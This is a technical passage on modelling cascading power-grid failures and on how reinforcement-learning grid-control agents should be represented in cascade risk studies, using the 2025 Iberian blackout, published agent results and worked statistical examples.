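Frequency depends on the balance between production and demand, which the simulator restores at every step by adjusting the output of some plants. Versions of Grid2Op before 1.11.0 did not check whether those plants could change their output that fast. Newer versions can end the episode if the plants could not, but this check is off by default.

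OPA, an established cascade model by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research centre PSERC and the University of Alaska, has simpler physics than Grid2Op. It uses a linear approximation of power flow without voltage or frequency. Overloaded lines fail with a set probability. After each round of failures, an optimiser redispatches plants and sheds load if that is not enough. Despite its simpler physics, OPA continues until no more lines fail, and its main result is the load lost.

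The Manchester model solves the full alternating-current power flow equations. When they have no solution, it sheds load until they do. It also represents load shedding triggered by low frequency and relays that disconnect healthy equipment by mistake.

A third approach is to force the cascade onwards. In the study described in VeraGrid's *Cascading*, the program removes lines whose probability of overload is above a threshold. If there are none, it removes the most critically loaded line anyway. It stops when the grid has split into a set number of islands or it reaches a step limit. This helps find weak points, but it can't show how likely the cascade is, since some of the failures happen only because the program forces them.

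Dynamic simulators follow the grid from one moment to the next. Virtual Twin's *Cascading Failure* implements a simple one from a 2018 paper by Schäfer, Witthaut, Timme and Latora. It uses the swing equation, which in its usual form is

$$M_i\ddot\theta_i=P_i-D_i\dot\theta_i+\sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the phase angle at point $i$ of the grid, $M_i$ is the inertia of the machines there, $D_i$ is damping, and $P_i$ is the power they produce or, if negative, consume. The term $K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$ is the flow between points $i$ and $j$. When this flow exceeds the line's limit, the line disconnects and $K_{ij}$ becomes zero.

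This can change the result even for an outage that looks harmless. In the three-line example, losing line 2 raises the flows on lines 1 and 3 from 72 MW to 90 MW, which is within their limits. But the flows swing before they settle. With no damping and a small swing, they overshoot by 18 MW and peak at 108 MW. If the lines disconnect the moment they exceed 100 MW, the city loses both. Real lines don't overheat within seconds, so the outcome would depend on their relay settings. A steady-state simulator leaves out the swing, so it cannot show whether the relays would disconnect the lines.

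### The Iberian blackout as a test case

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

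Voltage depends on reactive power, which alternating-current equipment exchanges with the grid without doing useful work. If the grid has more reactive power than the equipment absorbs, voltage rises. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), high voltage is most common when transmission lines are lightly loaded.

Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If a group of plants absorbs 20 megavars of reactive power for every 100 MW it produces, a 500 MW drop in output cuts that absorption by 100 megavars. This raises the voltage, even if it is already too high.

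Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in the minute after 12:32. A transformer near Granada then disconnected because of high voltage. Each plant that disconnected after that had also been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and caused others to disconnect. The table compares these events with what an agent trained on line overloads could have done.

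| Time | Event | Agent trained on overloads |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two spells of oscillation; operators cut exports and reconnect lines | Cannot observe the oscillations, but could take similar actions |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as renewable output falls | Might observe the voltage, but has no reason to act on it |
| 12:32:57–12:33:18 | 2,010 MW of plants disconnect in three main groups | No opportunity to act between steps |
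| 12:33:19–12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism and separate from the rest of Europe | No opportunity to act between steps |

The last connection was lost 84 seconds after the voltage began to rise, which is less than a third of a Grid2Op step. Under Grid2Op's rules, the episode would have ended when the first 355 MW of generation was lost near Granada. It would have counted as the same failure whether the cascade stopped there or went on to cut off 31,538 MW of demand.

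Even a faster agent might not have acted. Dogoulis and Cordy's graph network receives voltages and reactive power among its inputs, but their agent acts only when the highest line loading passes a threshold. Low loading was part of the problem in Spain. When operators reduced exports and reconnected lines to damp the oscillations, loadings fell and voltages rose. A reward like that of Matavalam and colleagues, which increases as loadings fall, would have scored those changes as an improvement.

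There was more time for prevention. ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, about two hours or 24 steps before the collapse. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. Spain also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators could not switch in the rest by hand fast enough.

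A learned controller working in five-minute steps could in principle have prepared such reserves, but it would have needed voltage limits in its reward and control over the reactors, and the competition agents had neither. In slides on the blackout, Cambridge's energy policy research group (EPRG, 2026) reports that only ten conventional plants provided dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south. Some of those plants also fell short of the required response, so a controller that assumed they would all meet it could have overestimated its reserves.

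Adding frequency to Grid2Op would not be enough to reproduce this blackout. Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. UKERC quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. A simulator would need the plants' voltage controls and actual relay settings, some of which disconnected plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces the event on a standard IEEE test system, so the obstacle is the choice of model rather than the size of the grid.

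The case is extreme for agents trained on overloads. Overloaded lines contributed much more to other blackouts, including the North American blackout of 2003. A topology agent could observe a cascade that spreads from line to line over tens of minutes, and might stop it.

### Agents trained to stop cascades

Matavalam and colleagues trained an agent for that kind of cascade on the 14-substation grid. Their first attempt, with a reward of 1 for each step survived and -1 for a blackout, could not run the grid for more than 50 steps after 5,000 training episodes. They then removed duplicate actions and redundant inputs, and replaced the reward with a sum over all lines. A line whose loading is $x$ contributes

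$$R(x)=\begin{cases}0.95-x, & x\le 0.95,\\ \alpha\,(0.95-x), & x>0.95.\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=10$, a line at 50% of its limit adds 0.45 to the reward and a line at 120% subtracts 2.5, so the agent incurs a penalty for overloading a line well before the blackout.

After another 5,000 episodes of training with these changes, the agent lasted more than 200 steps in a few scenarios, but it learned slowly and most scenarios still failed after 100 steps. A bad topology usually caused a blackout in fewer than five steps, so the agent saw little of the consequences. Matavalam and colleagues therefore relaxed the cascade rule at first and tightened it in stages.

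| Stage | Overload counter starts at | Tolerance | Immediate disconnection at | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never, in effect | – | Never, in effect | 1 |
| 2 | 200% of limit | 15 steps | Never, in effect | 5 |
| 3 | 100% of limit | 3 steps | 150% of limit | 10 |

Under the strictest rule, the agent completed 120 of 150 test scenarios, each about a week long. An agent trained with the same reward, but only at the third stage, completed just a few, and most of its runs ended within 500 steps. The agent trained in stages also did better than a search that simulated one step ahead.

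The relaxed stages let the agent learn from overloads that would normally have ended the episode. But during the first stage the overloaded lines stayed in service, so the agent learned to manage a grid that was still intact. This prepared it to prevent the first disconnection, but much less to contain a cascade after several lines had disconnected. The 2019 environment also had no unplanned line failures, so the 80% success rate does not measure performance after a new outage.

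Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues (2024), in *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures*, trained agents that only switch lines on and off. Removing a line at random often causes a blackout, which makes ordinary trial and error inefficient. They guided it with an estimate of how the flow on line $\ell$ changes when line $k$ goes out:

$$F_\ell^{\text{after}}\approx F_\ell+d_{\ell k}F_k.$$

The factor $d_{\ell k}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that moves to line $\ell$. In the three-line example, two-thirds of line 3's flow moves to line 1, which then carries $72+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 72=120$ MW. During training, the agent tried line removals that this formula predicted would relieve the most heavily loaded line without overloading another. It also tried reconnecting lines.

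The test scenarios lasted up to 8,062 steps, or about 28 days. The table gives average survival in steps.

| Controller | 36 substations | 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 4,734 | 4,372 |
| Reconnects lines only | 4,744 | 2,814 |
| Optimiser for line switching | 4,063 | 4,004 |
| Learned, random exploration | 5,929 | 4,813 |
| Learned, guided exploration | 6,657 | 5,767 |

With guided exploration, the agent survived 41% longer than the do-nothing baseline on the smaller grid and 32% longer on the larger one. The guided and random agents in each pair trained for the same time, so the gain over random exploration probably comes from the guidance. Reconnecting lines as soon as possible made survival much worse on the larger grid, so it is not always a safe default.

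Dwivedi and colleagues do not report how much load each blackout would have cut off. When the larger grid was under stress, 73% of the guided agent's decisions removed a line. Removing lines can stop an overload from spreading, but it leaves fewer routes for power if another line fails. The agent lasted almost five days longer on average than the do-nothing baseline, but its blackouts could have been larger than the baseline's.

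## Representing a learned agent in a cascade study

A cascade study needs a rule for how the people or programs running the grid respond to each failure. Modellers have usually treated human operators as ideal optimisers, left them out, or given them a probability of making mistakes.

### How cascade studies treat human operators

OPA, the cascade model described above, uses an optimiser in place of the operator. *Resilience and performance of the power grid with high penetration of renewable* (2020) applies OPA to the Balearic Islands. Each line has a small chance of failing every day, and the optimiser redispatches power after every failure, like an operator who always knows the state of the grid and acts at once. *Management of Cascading Outage Risk Based on Risk Gradient and Markovian Tree* (2017) also uses an optimiser, because cascades usually develop slowly at first and leave time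 to adjust generation and cut demand.

*Statistical Classification of Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2010) leaves operators out because it models periods too short for them to redispatch. Whether this is reasonable depends on the stage of the blackout. In *Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena*, Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen divide blackouts into a slow stage and a fast one, and study what happens when operators respond badly in the early stages.

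Anghel, Werley and Motter, in *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, simulate an operator who can make mistakes. When a line overloads, the operator switches it off with probability $p_1$, misses the overload with probability $p_2$, and redispatches and cuts demand with probability $p_3$. If the operator misses the overload, the line heats up until it fails and needs repair.

To show how much the response matters, they removed four high-voltage lines from a model grid with 100 nodes and about 2,000 MW of local demand. The last column gives the load lost multiplied by the duration.

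| Response | Load lost | Duration | Energy not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 974 MW | 21.3 hours | 20,700 MWh |
| Cut demand only | 108 MW | 25 hours | 2,700 MWh |
| Cut demand and redispatch | 73 MW | 25 hours | 1,800 MWh |

Other models make the chance of a mistake depend on the state of the grid. Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues (2018), in *Impacts of Operators’ Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids During Cascading Failures*, used historical data and interviews with operators. They start from a basic error probability, 1% for diagnosing a problem, and multiply it by factors for time pressure and stress. They then reduce the probability that the cascade stops after $F$ line failures:

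$$P(\text{stops})=P_{\text{stop}}(F)\,\big(1-b\times\text{error probability}\big).$$

Here $P_{\text{stop}}(F)$ comes from simulations in which operators always respond correctly, and $b$ sets how much an error matters at that stage. For the 118-bus test grid, the paper's settings give the following values for a diagnosis.

| Lines failed | Time factor | Stress factor | Error probability | $b$ | Chance of stopping multiplied by |
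|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5, all small | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.99 |
| 6 to 10, or a medium-sized line | 1 | 2 | 2% | 2.5 | 0.95 |
| 11 to 50, or a large line | 10 | 5 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| More than 50 | – | – | – | 0 | 1 |

If a perfect operator has a 30% chance of stopping the cascade after 20 failures, this operator has a 7.5% chance. After 50 failures, errors no longer matter because a large blackout has already happened. The values of $b$ are assumptions, and Wang and colleagues call the study preliminary.

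Shuvro, Das and colleagues (2019), in *Correlating Grid-operators' Performance with Cascading Failures in Smart-Grids*, add the operators' training and experience. They assume the error probability changes in only one direction as more lines fail. Kamyab, Henneaux and Labeau (2024) distinguish between failing to diagnose a problem and failing to carry out the remedy. An earlier paper by Kamyab points out that operators under pressure may take actions that make matters worse, and that most methods for assessing cascade risk do not represent this realistically.

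Some studies focus on human response time. *The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution* (2016), for example, simulates how long operators take to decide but leaves the quality of their decisions to future work. For a learned agent, decision quality matters more than response time, because the agent decides in milliseconds and the uncertainty is whether its decision is right.

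### Five ways to represent the agent

A modeller can represent a learned agent as an ideal optimiser, as taking no action, as having a constant success rate, or as having a success rate that depends on the outage and the stress on the grid. The remaining option is to run the agent's own code inside the cascade simulation.

Treating a learned agent as an ideal optimiser has some support on small grids with no line failures. The networks trained by de Jong and colleagues completed between 99.97% and 100% of such days when the strongest search-based expert took over during overloads. Evidence from larger grids contradicts this assumption. Baidu's winning agent completed only 16 of the 24 NeurIPS 2020 weeks, although the organisers judged most of the unfinished weeks feasible. Penalising an agent during training for breaking limits also doesn't guarantee that it will respect them. Marchesini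 and colleagues trained an agent with explicit constraints on overloads and loss of supply, but it still performed poorly and often broke those constraints, even on the 14-substation grid.

An OPA-style optimiser can also be worse than a topology agent. In the earlier example of three lines between substations A and B, the loss of line 3 overloads line 1. If the city at B has no plant of its own, an optimiser that cannot change the topology has to cut 30 MW of demand, while an agent that splits substation A cuts none. But the competition agents could not shed load deliberately, as the optimiser can, so no test supports treating those agents as optimal once some customers have to lose power.

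An optimiser also needs a limit on how heavily it loads the lines. Anghel and colleagues compared several limits on their 100-node grid, with an operator who always responded. Keeping every line below 90% of its rating led to about 30 times as much unserved energy per hour as allowing lines to reach 100%, because the operator cut demand more often than necessary.

Representing the agent as taking no action is usually too pessimistic about the slow stage of a cascade. The better graph network of de Jong and colleagues completed 88.0% of days with a line outage that was absent from training, compared with 54.2% for a do-nothing agent. In the fast stage, assuming no action is reasonable for an agent that acts every five minutes. Wang and colleagues report that in the 2003 North American blackout, the first of several major lines in Ohio failed at 2:02 pm, and from 4:05 pm the cascade spread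 through the whole northeastern grid within five minutes. An agent would have had about two hours to act before the fast stage, and perhaps one step during it.

An agent's actions can be worse than no action, because they can cause a blackout that would not otherwise have happened. Do-nothing tests also don't show how large a blackout would be, since the simulator ends the episode at the first loss of supply.

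A constant success rate is easy to use, but published results vary too much to supply one. With the better of two hand-written rules, the PPO agents of Marchesini and colleagues survived 99% of the month on the 14-substation grid and 29% on the 36-substation grid with an opponent. These are also rates per month of operation, whereas a cascade study needs a rate per outage. If Baidu's agent faced seven attacks in each of the 24 weeks and only attacks caused failures, its record of 16 completed weeks implies a failure rate per attack of

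$$1-\left(\tfrac{16}{24}\right)^{1/7}\approx 5.6\%.$$

De Jong and colleagues' graph network failed on 12.0% of days with two held-out outages each, which the same calculation converts to 6.2% per outage. The network also failed on 3.3% of days with no outage, so some of those failures would have happened anyway. Allowing for them reduces the figure to 4.6%.

The time available to act also affects the success rate. Anghel and colleagues work it out from the line's temperature. In their model, a line that has settled at a fraction $x$ of its limit and then carries a fraction $y>1$ fails after

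$$t=\tau\ln\frac{y^2-x^2}{y^2-1},$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that depends on the line and the wind. Suppose $\tau$ is 15 minutes. In the three-line example, line 1 goes from 72% to 120% of its limit when line 3 fails, and overheats after about 11 minutes. Line 2 then goes from 60% to 180% and overheats after about four, which is less than one step. Grid2Op's default rules allow ten minutes in both cases. In the run by Anghel and colleagues, lines at about 120% stayed in service for 3.6 hours. A success rate measured in Grid2Op could therefore be too low for mild overloads and too high for severe ones.

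A success rate that depends on the outage and the stress on the grid fits the evidence better. Lack of practice with an outage raised the failure rate in the held-out test, and most of the weeks that no agent finished at NeurIPS 2020 were in winter, when demand is high. The human-error models provide a structure for such a rate, but their values would not carry over because a program does not get stressed or tired. An agent's errors also may not increase steadily with the number of failed lines, since it might do better on a pair of outages it has often practised than on a single outage it has never met.

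The held-out test covers only two lines and does not separate ordinary demand from high demand. A modeller who needs these rates for unseen outages at high demand, or for unfamiliar combinations of outages, has to assume them.

A study that runs the agent's own code doesn't need a chosen success rate, and it includes the effects of the agent's action list, thresholds and simulation checks. The computing time depends on how much the agent simulates. The times in the table are for an assumed study of 10,000 cascades with 20 decisions each, based on the decision times that de Jong and colleagues measured on the 14-substation grid.

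| Controller | Time per decision | Time for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network alone | 3.8 ms | 13 minutes |
| Graph network with simulation check | 15.8 ms | 53 minutes |
| Greedy expert | 0.68 s | 38 hours |
| N-1 expert | 4.7 s | 11 days |

The agent's inputs may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. De Jong and colleagues' neural networks take voltage and reactive power as inputs, but a cascade model that uses the linear approximation of power flow, such as OPA, calculates neither. If the modeller substitutes constants for them, every state will differ from those the neural network was trained on. A modeller should therefore first check that the agent performs about as well in the cascade model as in Grid2Op on the same outages.

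After the first loss of supply, the agent still chooses actions, but it is extrapolating from training on a grid that was supplying all its customers. The simulation calculates the consequences to the nearest megawatt, although no test supports the agent's behaviour in those states. The modeller could instead stop the agent at that point and calculate the result under several assumptions about what it would do next.

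### When an action makes matters worse

A success rate does not distinguish an agent that fails to help from one that does harm. The tests by de Jong and colleagues give a rough estimate of how common harmful actions are. When their simulation check rejects an action, the agent does nothing instead, so most of the failures the check prevents are ones where the agent's action was worse than doing nothing. The table gives the results for the better graph network.

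| Test | Days failed without check | Days failed with check | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outages | 3.3% | 0.65% | 80% |
| Training outages | 12.2% | 9.1% | 26% |
| Held-out outages | 12.0% | 8.5% | 29% |

Harmful actions apparently caused most of the failures when the grid was intact and at least a quarter when there were outages. The true share could be higher, because the check misses actions that do harm only later.

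Hand-written rules can do harm too. In simulations by Anghel and colleagues, some lines overheated and failed again soon after the operator reconnected them, because other lines were still out. Wang and colleagues leave reconnection out of their model because, they say, operators typically don't restore lines during a cascade. Many learned agents reconnect lines automatically, so a model built for human operators would not capture this risk.

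### An event tree with invented numbers

An event tree lists the possible outcomes at each stage of an event with their probabilities. In this invented example, every outage overloads another line. The agent has practised 80% of these outages and has not seen the other 20%. Demand is high in a fifth of the outages in each group. If the agent clears the overload, no customers lose power. If its response has no effect, the loss is the same as if nobody had acted. If the response makes matters worse, the loss is three times as large.

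| Outage and demand | Share of outages | Clears overload | No effect | Makes it worse | Loss if nobody acts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, ordinary | 64% | 97% | 2% | 1% | 200 MW | 10 MW |
| Familiar, high | 16% | 87% | 10% | 3% | 700 MW | 133 MW |
| Unseen, ordinary | 16% | 75% | 20% | 5% | 200 MW | 70 MW |
| Unseen, high | 4% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 700 MW | 630 MW |

For an unseen outage at high demand, for instance, the expected loss is 0.3 × 700 + 0.2 × 2,100 = 630 MW. The constant-rate version uses the agent's average success rate over all outages, 90%, and assumes that every failure has no effect.

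| Representation | Expected load lost per outage |
|---|---|
| Ideal optimiser | 0 MW |
| No action | 300 MW |
| Constant 90% success | 30 MW |
| Success depends on outage and demand | 64 MW |

The two versions with success rates use the same average rate, but one gives more than twice the loss of the other. About 10 MW of the difference arises because the agent fails more often at high demand, when each failure causes a larger loss. The other 24 MW comes from actions that increase the loss. Unseen outages at high demand make up 4% of outages but 39% of the expected loss.

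The largest difference in the example is 270 MW, between an agent that takes no action and one with a constant rate of 90%. Even if the modeller uses rates that depend on the outage and demand, the result varies with the assumptions behind those rates.

| Change to the assumptions | Expected load lost per outage |
|---|---|
| None | 64 MW |
| Unseen outages handled as well as familiar ones | 35 MW |
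| No effect after any unseen outage | 88 MW |
| Twice as many unseen outages | 94 MW |
| No failed response makes matters worse | 40 MW |
| Every failed response makes matters worse | 121 MW |

Varying the share of failures in which the agent does harm changes the result most, from 40 to 121 MW. This share is also the hardest assumption to check against published tests, which rarely separate harmful actions from useless ones and do not measure the load lost to harmful actions. With other input values, the share of unseen outages could matter more, so a modeller should repeat the comparison for the grid being studied.

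### What a small test set allows

An agent that never fails in a short test can still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, independently each time, the probability of no failures in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Episodes without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
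|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After adversarial training, the KAIST agent in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* had no blackouts in ten evaluation episodes without attacks. By this calculation, its failure rate under those conditions could be as high as 26% per three-day episode. Testing it again on the same ten scenarios would lower this upper bound by less than the formula gives, because the runs are not independent.

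When an agent fails some of its tests, the range of plausible failure rates is also wide. Baidu's agent failed in eight of the 24 competition weeks, which gives a standard 95% interval of 16% to 55% for its failure rate. This interval treats the weeks as a random sample, although the organisers picked them to represent particular problems. A modeller who uses the observed 33% without the interval overstates how precisely the rate is known from 24 weeks.

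All these bounds apply only to conditions like those in the test. The same KAIST agent survived an average of only 333 of 864 steps in the worst of its tests against the learned adversary. Adding a thousand more episodes without attacks to the original ten would not have revealed this weakness.

Mixing conditions in one test set can hide the same problem. Suppose an agent completes 24 episodes, each with one outage, but only two of the outages are unseen. The bound on its overall failure rate is 12%, but for unseen outages alone it is 78%, because only two episodes test them.

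Marchesini and colleagues propose that test environments cover every possible loss of a single component, or use adversaries tailored to the agent, instead of random opponents. On the 36-substation grid, testing the loss of each of the 59 lines in 24 different weeks would take 1,416 runs. Even if the agent survived all 24 runs for a line, the upper bound on its failure rate for that line would still be 12%.

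### When agents in several areas fail together

Separate agents that control neighbouring areas may not fail independently. If three agents each fail after 10% of outages, multiplying the probabilities gives a joint failure rate of 0.1%, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Three identical agents facing the same unfamiliar state could all make the same mistake, and the probability of a joint failure would then approach 10%.

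In a simple model that covers the range in between, some event makes all three agents fail at once with probability $c$, and otherwise each agent fails independently with probability $q$. Keeping each agent's total failure rate at 10% requires $c+(1-c)q=0.1$. The probability that all three fail is then $c+(1-c)q^3$.

| Probability of the shared event | All three areas fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
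| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

A shared event with a probability of 1% makes a joint failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if the agents failed independently. If each area loses 1,000 MW when its agent fails, the expected total loss is 300 MW in every row, even though the chance of losing 3,000 MW at once rises from one in 1,000 to as much as one in ten. The expected loss would also rise if areas normally help each other but cannot do so when all three are in trouble.

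Software failures, like unfamiliar outages, could affect several agents at once, because agents that rely on the same software for their data would all receive the same wrong information. Wang and colleagues recount that before the 2003 blackout, an operator forgot to restart a power-flow monitoring tool, and the alarm system in an Ohio control room later failed.

Agents can also fail together because each one checks its own action without accounting for the others' actions. Suppose a line between two areas has 50 MW of spare capacity, and the agents on either side each simulate an action that adds 40 MW to it. Both actions pass, and together they put the line 30 MW over its limit. This can happen even if the two agents have different policies and have trained extensively on the outage.

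In attack experiments by Pan and colleagues, an adversary trained against one agent also did severe damage to another, which gives some reason to expect different agents to share failures. But the experiments did not test the second agent against random attacks, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from what the adversary had learned about the first. The attacked lines may also have been weak points of that grid.

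In a model with several areas, it matters whether the failures came from weak lines or from flaws in the policies. If weak lines caused them, there would be no particular reason to expect agents in areas with different lines to fail together, unless a storm or high demand exposed weak points in all of them. If the policies had similar flaws, agents could fail together even on different grids. Each agent ran alone on the same grid, so the experiments cannot distinguish these cases or be used to estimate how often agents in neighbouring areas would fail at the same time.

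A modeller could measure this by placing the agents in all three areas of one simulated grid, running the same storms and demand through it many times, and comparing the rate of joint failures with the product of the separate failure rates. Repeating the runs with search-based controllers would show how many of the joint failures were avoidable. Without such a test, the modeller can calculate the blackout risk for joint failure rates of both 0.1% and 10%. If the conclusion changes, it depends on an assumption about shared failure that no published experiment has tested.
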